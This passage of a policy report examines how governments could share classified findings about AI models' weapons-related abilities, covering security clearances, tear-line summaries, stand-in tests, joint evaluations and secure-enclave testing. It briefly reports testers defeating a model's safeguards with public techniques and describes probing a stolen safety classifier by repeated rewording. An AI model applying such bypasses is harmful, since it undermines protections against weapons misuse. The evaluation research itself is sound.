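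Vetting itself probably takes much less time than the residence period. Britain's vetting service aimed to finish 85% of SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95, but it missed its targets from 2021, according to *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, a report by the NAO, the public spending watchdog. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis (2025) reported that the service was meeting all its targets again. The government keeps the detailed waiting times secret (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*), but if the targets are unchanged, most people should get a DV decision in about three months.

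A three-month wait for clearance can still put off a scientist with other offers. The government's guidance for applicants, also called *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, advises people not to leave their current job until they have clearance. If officials refuse clearance, they may not be able to explain why, and someone without a job offer cannot appeal. Departments can appoint people conditionally while vetting continues, which would let a new virologist start on unclassified work.

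A British clearance belongs to the employer that sponsored it, so a researcher who moves from UK AISI to the Canadian institute cannot take hers with her. Staff exchanges like those Britain has discussed with Canada and the United States would need the two governments involved to arrange access for each person. Otherwise, the visitor could work only on the host's unclassified projects.

### Japan's second clearance law

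Japan has a clearance system under a 2013 law on state secrets, but it covers only highly sensitive information (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2024). In May 2024, Japan's parliament passed a second law to protect less sensitive secrets about the economy. Vetting under that law began on 16 May 2025.

The law covers unpublished government information about essential public services and the supply chains of vital products, if a leak could harm national security. This includes some information received from foreign governments, according to Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *Only Those Who Pass Evaluation* lists AI among the sectors concerned, alongside electricity, telecommunications, finance and semiconductors.

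Officials may vet people only with their consent. Investigators working for the prime minister look into matters such as criminal records, past mishandling of information, drug use, mental health and debts, according to an official summary from Japanese Law Translation. Clearance lasts 10 years. Anyone who leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years, pay a fine of up to 5 million yen, or both.

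Agencies can also share this information with approved companies, whose employees go through the same vetting. This could help an AI institute that hires outside specialists.

It is less clear that the law would help Japan's AI institute receive a finding about weapons. A US warning that a chatbot could help someone attack Japan's electricity grid would fit the law well, because it would help protect an essential service. The biological report in the earlier example fits less well, because Japanese officials would have to connect it to something like keeping hospitals running. The 2013 law seems a better match, since it covers counterterrorism as well as defence, diplomacy and espionage, and protects more sensitive information.

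People cleared under the 2013 law can handle information protected by the new one, but the official summary does not mention the reverse. If the institute's biologists were cleared only under the new law, they might still be unable to read the biological report.

Japan may gain more from the new law as a supplier of findings. An agency may give protected information to a foreign government that guards it equally well, if the agency that classified it agrees. If Japanese testers found that a model could help someone disable a water system, Japan could offer the result to the United States in confidence, which could help Japan get more from Washington in return.

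Outsiders cannot yet tell how widely Japan uses the system. As of June 2026, Hamamoto (2026) had found no published count of people vetted. He also found no agreement under which Japan and another country accept each other's clearances. His article, *What Is Japan's Security Clearance System?*, appears on the website of a company that sells export-control software. It is unclear whether anyone at Japan's AI institute has a clearance under either law.

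Japan's cabinet has also approved a National Intelligence Bureau, to open on 31 July 2026, according to Japan Today's *Japan to launch new intelligence bureau on July 31* (2026). The bureau is a more obvious recipient for an American finding about weapons than the AI institute. If it received one, its officials would have to decide, like their counterparts at GCHQ, whether the institute needed to know.

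### A two-tier Network

The United States separated weapons testing from the Network's work on the day the Network began, 20 November 2024. NIST's launch announcement presented both the Network and the TRAINS Taskforce. The Network's first joint test covered only harmless subjects, while nuclear, chemical and biological testing went to the taskforce, whose members are all American agencies.

The American position does not seem to have softened since. In a February 2026 update, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to advocate for American interests and rigorous measurement. The other members presumably pursue their own interests there too, but the statement gives them little reason to expect classified findings.

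This does little harm to most of the Network's work, because a tester in Singapore can compare benchmarks or improve record-keeping without any secrets. The division would matter more if Britain and Canada began to receive American findings regularly and most other members did not. Suppose UK AISI, which coordinates the Network, learned from a secret report that a common test misses a dangerous ability. If the report's owner agreed, UK AISI could recommend a different method, but it could not explain what was wrong with the old one. Testers in Kenya or Singapore would have to decide whether to spend scarce time on the new method without seeing the evidence for it. If they adopted it and the report was wrong, the mistake would spread to institutes that could not detect it.

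The Canadian institute's proposal to be open about the purpose and method of evaluations would only partly solve this. Other members could run a similar test, but they would not know whether the secret result justified running one.

Clearances also divide people within an institute. UK AISI's *Director AISI*, a job notice from June 2026, requires only SC, although the director will lead the institute's work with the national security community and advise ministers. The virologist needs DV, so under these minimum requirements she could read a Top Secret codeword report that the director could not. The director may well hold DV in practice, but many of the institute's roughly 200 staff will not, and they may include a statistician who would have noticed that the test had too few participants.

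Ministers who can read the report may also be unable to share its evidence. Suppose a science minister reads that a popular model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, and wants to restrict its sale. The trade minister asks for the evidence. The science minister can share it only if the trade minister also needs to know and the purpose for which the US government sent the report covers trade decisions. Otherwise, the science minister can only ask the trade minister to trust the finding. The same is true when a journalist or the model's developer asks.

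Britain has slightly more flexibility with its own secrets. In exceptional cases, someone who has passed only the basic pre-employment check can see British Secret material under supervision, if a security team authorises it in writing. An uncleared adviser could therefore read a Secret British test report, but not an American one, because the exception covers only British material.

Governments outside the inner group face a harder problem, because the United States may ask them to act on findings they cannot see. If it advises Kenya to stop its university laboratories from using a particular model and says the reasons are secret, Kenyan officials cannot tell whether the model guided novices through a whole procedure or only scored a few points higher than its predecessor. They also cannot tell whether the United States ran a trial or relied on experts' estimates, which can be far too high.

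Kenya could block the model and deprive its scientists of a useful tool, or ignore the warning and risk being wrong about a serious danger. It will probably decide based on how much it trusts Washington in general, which has little to do with the model. Each further warning may also be less persuasive than the last, because a government that complies and sees no attack cannot tell whether complying prevented one.

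### The case for narrow access

One argument for strict rules is that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each institute that receives a finding has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With three recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%, and with ten it is nearly 10%. If one of the ten has a 10% risk instead, the chance almost doubles, to about 18%. This is a good reason for the United States to inspect a country's security before sharing, instead of treating all members of a network alike.

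A leak would also hurt recipients that had not caused it. If a newspaper published the score a named model got without safeguards, the agency that produced the score might suspend sharing with all recipients until it found the source, which could take months.

Narrow access can also make a report more useful. An official writing for ten governments will leave out whatever any one of them might mishandle. If she is writing for one trusted partner, she can include the questions, the settings and the graders' doubts, which another institute needs to check the result. Intelligence sharing has followed this pattern, with the Five Eyes agreeing to a much freer exchange than the larger NATO alliance did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the five countries were already unusually close allies. But if all ten members of the Network had to receive the same report, it might well be too vague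 for any of them to use.

These arguments justify excluding a country that cannot protect secrets. They do less to justify Homeland Security's decision, in the example, to leave Japan off the biological report merely because nobody had sent Tokyo that kind of report before. Adding Japan would slightly raise the risk of a leak, but it would also let another group of scientists look for errors.

The residence rules have a similar drawback. They sensibly exclude people about whom investigators know too little, but most of those people would never have leaked anything. UK AISI wants its virologist to distinguish scientifically meaningful answers from "merely plausible-sounding" ones. If the best candidate arrived in Britain three years ago, the institute may have to hire someone easier to vet but worse at spotting wrong answers.

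## What can governments share when the finding must stay secret?

A government that cannot send an ally a classified report can still send something less revealing, from a one-line warning to a test the ally runs itself. The members of the International Network have not settled what they should share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists as an open question what evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

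Suppose Homeland Security tests a new model, Model X, with its safeguards removed. Model X answers 14 of 20 secret biology questions correctly, while the previous model answered 5. The table shows what a foreign institute might receive, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Option | What the institute would receive |
|---|---|
| Bare warning or rating | "Model X: high concern for biological misuse" |
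| Tear-line summary | "Model X helps trained biologists more than earlier models did. Moderate confidence." |
| Test methods without the questions | The number of questions, how experts chose them, the model's settings and the marking scale |
| Safeguard built from secret knowledge | A restricted list of warning signs in conversations, or a classifier based on it |
| Unclassified stand-in test | Harmless tasks meant to call on the same abilities |
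| Cleared liaison officer | Advice from one of its own staff, who has read the full report |
| Joint test | The questions, the answers and a part in the marking |

### Warnings and summaries

The institute learns from a bare warning which model to worry about and roughly how much. It can then test Model X first or advise ministries to delay using it, but it can't judge whether the warning is right. If the warning leaked, attackers would learn that Model X is worth trying. Leaving out the model's name would remove that risk, but it would also remove most of the warning's value.

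Governments could make ratings more useful by agreeing beforehand what each level means. For example, "high" might mean that a model would save a trained biologist months of work. The sender could also say whether a rating is based on a trial or on expert judgement, without revealing the test questions or answers.

Giving warnings without the evidence behind them is an established practice in intelligence work. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes one called "Duty to Warn", which concerns threats to people's lives. There is no public example of one government sending another such a warning about an AI model's weapons knowledge. The closest case is probably NNSA's decision to give Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance about Claude.

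A tear line is the point in a classified report below which the author writes for more readers or at a lower level of classification. ODNI's September 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, sets the American rules. It calls for tear lines to be written "for the broadest possible readership" that the protection of sources and methods allows (quoted in Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2012).

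Tear lines work well when a report's substance is separate from the way an agency obtained it. Port officials can act on a warning of an attack without knowing who the informant was. But readers need to know much about how an AI test was run to judge its result, so a summary that conceals the method leaves the institute relying on the sender's judgement. Nuclear findings are even harder to share because the substance itself may be Restricted Data. NNSA could then be barred from sending a finding to Japan even after removing every detail of how it ran the test.

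If the summary of Model X leaked, attackers would learn the model's name and who benefits most from it. Intelligence agencies routinely write tear lines, but there is no public example of one about a model's weapons knowledge. The directive sets policy for intelligence agencies, which do not include CAISI or NNSA, so a finding from either might not get a tear line unless an intelligence agency wrote it up.

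### Methods and safeguards

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends describing a sensitive set of questions without releasing it. Evaluators would explain how they created and checked the questions, provide general data about them and perhaps add made-up examples. The questions themselves would go only to vetted recipients with a legitimate need to know.

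With that description, a foreign institute could tell whether Homeland Security had asked Model X 20 questions or 2,000, and whether the model had one try at each or 50. It could also build a similar test. But even a list of topics might reveal secrets, and the instructions that drew the best answers from the model would also help an attacker. Evaluators often publish their methods while holding back the questions, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test. It is not publicly known whether any government has done this for a classified weapons test.

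The Network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), is little help in describing such a test. It covers tests that a computer marks and leaves out red-teaming, expert assessment and studies of human uplift, the methods that weapons testing depends on most. Members may cover these methods in later guides, but AISI reported that after the Seoul meeting they planned to concentrate on AI agents.

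A government can also help others build safeguards without sharing the findings behind them. NNSA did this when it wrote a list of risk indicators that Anthropic could read and turn into a classifier. An allied institute with the same list could check whether developers in its own country detect the same kinds of conversations, though it would not learn whether any model can help build a weapon.

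One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that this was possible because both sides gained from preventing accidents and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

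An AI classifier is hard to share safely because someone with a stolen copy could try different wordings until one got through, and could use the blocked attempts to work out parts of the secret list behind it. The owner could instead keep the classifier on its own computers and label conversations for allies, but the allies would then have to hand over their users' conversations. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has announced giving the list or the classifier to a foreign government.

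### Two models with the same open score

A stand-in test is more ambitious because it gives the institute its own evidence about Model X. The tasks are unclassified and harmless, so testers need no clearances. A leak would do little damage beyond letting developers train their models on the questions. Testers of biological risk already use stand-ins widely, as in the laboratory trials with novices.

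It is hard to know whether the stand-in measures the right thing. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether a test directly measures the ability they care about, is only related to it, or predicts a real outcome. If it is only related, they need evidence for the connection. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a score supports statistical predictions about other tasks drawn from the same set, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

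Consider two invented models:

| Model | Open test of laboratory troubleshooting | Secret test based on past weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 8 of 40 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 26 of 40 |

Perhaps both models know the standard laboratory manuals equally well, but model B is much better at solving problems with missing information. The secret test requires this constantly, but the open test rarely does. An institute with only the open scores would treat the models alike, and so would either miss the danger from B or restrict A needlessly. Adding another thousand questions to the open test would make the 70% score more precise but wouldn't reveal the difference.

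To find out how well the open test predicts the secret one, someone with a clearance would have to run both tests on many models and compare the scores. A correlation of 0 would mean that the open score doesn't help predict the secret score, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly. If eight models produced a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.94, so the open test might still be useless. With 30 models, the interval would narrow to about 0.45 to 0.85.

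To reach thirty models, an institute would have to include mostly old ones. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on nearly any two tests will rise together across several generations. The institute needs to know whether the open test can distinguish between this year's models, and there may be only five or six of those.

The scores used to compare an open stand-in test with the secret test may also have to stay secret. They show how each named model did on the secret test, which is what an attacker would most like to know. Publishing only the correlation between the two tests is safer. But if the correlation were very high, anyone could use the open scores to estimate the secret ones, which would strengthen the case for restricting the stand-in test's results too.

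A government could instead share a single cut-off. It might tell allies that no model scoring below 40 on the open test has done alarmingly well on the secret one. Allies could then set weak models aside and focus on the rest, without learning how the stronger models compare. The rule would need a lot of evidence. If 20 models had scored below 40 and none had raised concern, the true share of alarming models among low scorers could still be as high as 14%. A later model with an unusual mix of abilities might also be an exception.

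### Liaison staff and joint tests

A foreign institute could instead post a cleared scientist to Washington. She would read the full report on Model X and advise her colleagues at home within limits that Homeland Security had agreed to. She might tell them to give the model longer tasks without explaining which secret question prompted the advice. She could also ask follow-up questions and notice a badly designed test, which a written summary wouldn't allow.

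A government could let an ally's liaison officer read its classified test reports and advise her own government without explaining the reasons. Armed forces and intelligence agencies routinely exchange liaison officers. The AI institutes have discussed staff exchanges, but none has announced a liaison officer who reads another government's classified test reports. The government sharing the reports would have to trust the officer with everything she reads, and her colleagues at home would have to trust her judgement. Even unexplained advice can reveal part of a secret if it is too specific. The usual markings and nuclear agreements would still apply, so this option helps Britain far more than Japan or Kenya.

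In a joint test, both institutes would see how the model behaved and could debate how to score it before either committed to a conclusion. The host would reveal its questions, its methods and any gaps in its knowledge. The developer would also have to agree to let both governments test the model.

The Network's first three joint tests were much less sensitive than this. In the first, a 2024 trial of Llama 3.1 405B, the testers used three public benchmarks, one of them a set of primary-school mathematics problems. NIST said the aim was to explore questions of method, not to produce new safety results.

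The second test, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, and does not include the United States.

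In the third exercise, in July 2025, members tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools over many steps. One part dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other with hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Hacking is a national security issue, but the testers used public benchmarks and were mainly interested in how to run such tests. The published descriptions of the three exercises do not mention testing for nuclear or biological weapons risk.

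The American and British institutes have gone further by testing models together. UK AISI lists two joint pre-release evaluations, one of an Anthropic model and one of OpenAI's o1. The Anthropic test covered biology. With access to specialist software, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and altering DNA and protein sequences, according to *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy. The testers also defeated the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available techniques.

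The US and British governments have jointly tested an unreleased model on biology and published results, with the developer's cooperation. This is weak evidence that they would do the same with secret questions. They have not announced a joint nuclear test, which would have to involve NNSA and its British counterparts as well as the two AI institutes.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), a King's College London paper, contains the most developed proposal for deciding what to share. It covers everything an institute might pass to the Network. The proposal starts with information that would be useful to share, then asks whether any of it is proprietary to a company and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks.

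If both answers are no, the institute should share it by default. These cases, which Thurnherr calls "No Brainers", include testing standards, software for running tests, and lessons about building an institute.

If the answer to either question is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institute should keep it from the Network for now but might share it with individual allies. Results shared before a model's release are High Trust because a leak could help the developer's competitors and lead the developer to stop cooperating with the institute. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the information falls into a "Gray Area", where the institute decides case by case. This includes detailed test methods and results shared after release.

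The table applies her tiers to weapons findings.

| Information | Thurnherr's tier | Biological version | Nuclear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | Share by default | Mostly the same | General parts only, because the marking standard may contain Restricted Data |
| Detailed test methods | Grey area | Grey area, or high trust if they draw on intelligence | High trust if they reveal what weapons experts consider hard |
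| Results after a model's release | Grey area | Default for harmless stand-in trials, high trust for a named model without safeguards | High trust, and the law may bar sharing |
| Results before release | High trust | High trust | High trust, and the law may bar sharing |

The sorting works fairly well for biology once the categories are finer. Thurnherr notes that results on some topics may be much more sensitive than others and that later work should split the categories.

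Her framework works less well for nuclear findings. Its tiers depend heavily on timing, since a result becomes easier to share once a company has released the model and has fewer commercial secrets to protect. But release doesn't make weapons information less sensitive. If anything, the result becomes more useful to an attacker, who can now use the model. The framework also has the institute decide what to share, but for Restricted Data the Atomic Energy Act already determines much of that decision, and NNSA owns the finding.

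Open-weight models are a problem in both fields. A finding that one of them gives real help with a biological weapon falls into the high-trust category, so the Network's other members would not receive it by default, even though their citizens can already download the model. Thurnherr weighs the harm from a leak more carefully than the harm from leaving other governments unprepared. It would help to add a third question about what happens if the recipient doesn't find out.

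The Canadian AI Safety Institute sorts findings by audience instead, separating the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. This handles the open-weight case better, because an institute can warn other governments without telling the public. The Canadian institute names the Network's members as suitable recipients for details of how testers broke a model's safeguards, which allows more sharing than Thurnherr's default. But it doesn't say what to do when only some of those members have staff with security clearances.

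### Proving a result without showing it

Some of these compromises might be unnecessary if a machine could process the secrets and release only the result. Engineers have worked on versions of this idea for testing AI models and for inspecting nuclear warheads.

The AI version helps an ally that wants to put its own secret questions to an American model. The ally doesn't want the developer to see the questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem.

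A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The enclave first produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides use the fingerprint to check that this is the software they agreed to, then send in the model and the questions over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to the intended recipients, and shuts down.

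In 2024, UK AISI and Anthropic tried evaluating a model in a secure enclave with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this. Instead of sensitive material, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes. The computers needed 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on the test and approving it.

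Google DeepMind announced the first trials of double-blind AI evaluation with real secrets on 27 August 2026. AVERI, an independent evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from an industry benchmark, including some on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's institute separately used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's files, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, suggest that the method will matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as those by government bodies.

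That is an advance, especially for Singapore, which ran confidential questions on a company's private model without a security clearance. The trials still fall well short of a classified test. The technical report in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) does not mention any classified material or give the model's scores. Some of Google's code could not be opened to inspection, and AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement.

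The trials also relied heavily on Google, which ran the cloud, owned the model and provided the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude against them. This reliance on Google may be good enough for a benchmark, but a government would be unwise to accept it for questions based on intelligence. The test also ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together, which creates more ways for information to leak.

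Marking the answers is another obstacle. AVERI's staff decrypted them and marked them by hand. If the questions were secret, the markers would need clearances, and for nuclear questions they would also need knowledge of weapons. CAISI is still interested in the approach, and NIST has an agreement with OpenMined to develop tests that protect both developers' models and other people's data.

Warhead inspectors have a problem similar to that of an ally receiving an American finding. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner must keep the design secret from them. One answer is an information barrier, an automated system that takes sensitive measurements and displays only "valid" or "invalid". Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) warn in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that either side might tamper with such a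 system, and that building one both sides trust has proved difficult.

A similar box could in theory mark a model's answers. The United States would load it with the secret answer key, an ally would enter Model X's answers, and the box would display only "pass" or "fail". The ally could cheat by running it repeatedly. It could take a set of answers one mark short of a pass, change one answer, and run the box again. If the result changed to "pass", the new answer was right, and the box would have confirmed a secret, as Hans Bethe's affidavit did in 1979. The United States would have to limit the number of runs and mark many answers together.

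Philippe and colleagues tested a different approach, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. They compared objects by passing neutrons through them onto detectors. Suppose a genuine object would add 700 marks at one spot on a detector. The owner secretly puts 500 marks there beforehand. A genuine object brings the total to 1,200, which is what an unmarked detector would record with no object in the way, so the inspector learns only that the object matches. A fake that lets more neutrons through might bring the total to 1,400. The inspector randomly chooses which prepared detectors go with which object, so an owner who prepares some to suit a fake can't be sure they will be used with it.

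With ten objects and a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, an owner who cheated in the best possible way would escape detection 19% of the time. Inspectors could lower that by repeating the test. In the experiment, the researchers could confirm a matching pattern of aluminium and steel cubes and tell it apart from significantly different ones. They did not test warheads, and they used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. A real inspection would also need at least one warhead that everybody accepted as genuine, and the design would stay secret only if the owner prepared the detectors honestly. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes a related method using slower neutrons, but tests it only in computer simulations.

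These methods do not transfer easily to AI, because they establish whether two objects match. An institute wants to know whether a model's answer would work, and it has no reference to compare the answer with. A mathematical version might let the United States prove that it had put the same questions to every model and added up the marks correctly, but not that the questions were relevant or the answer key was right. An ally without its own weapons experts would still have to take those two claims on trust.
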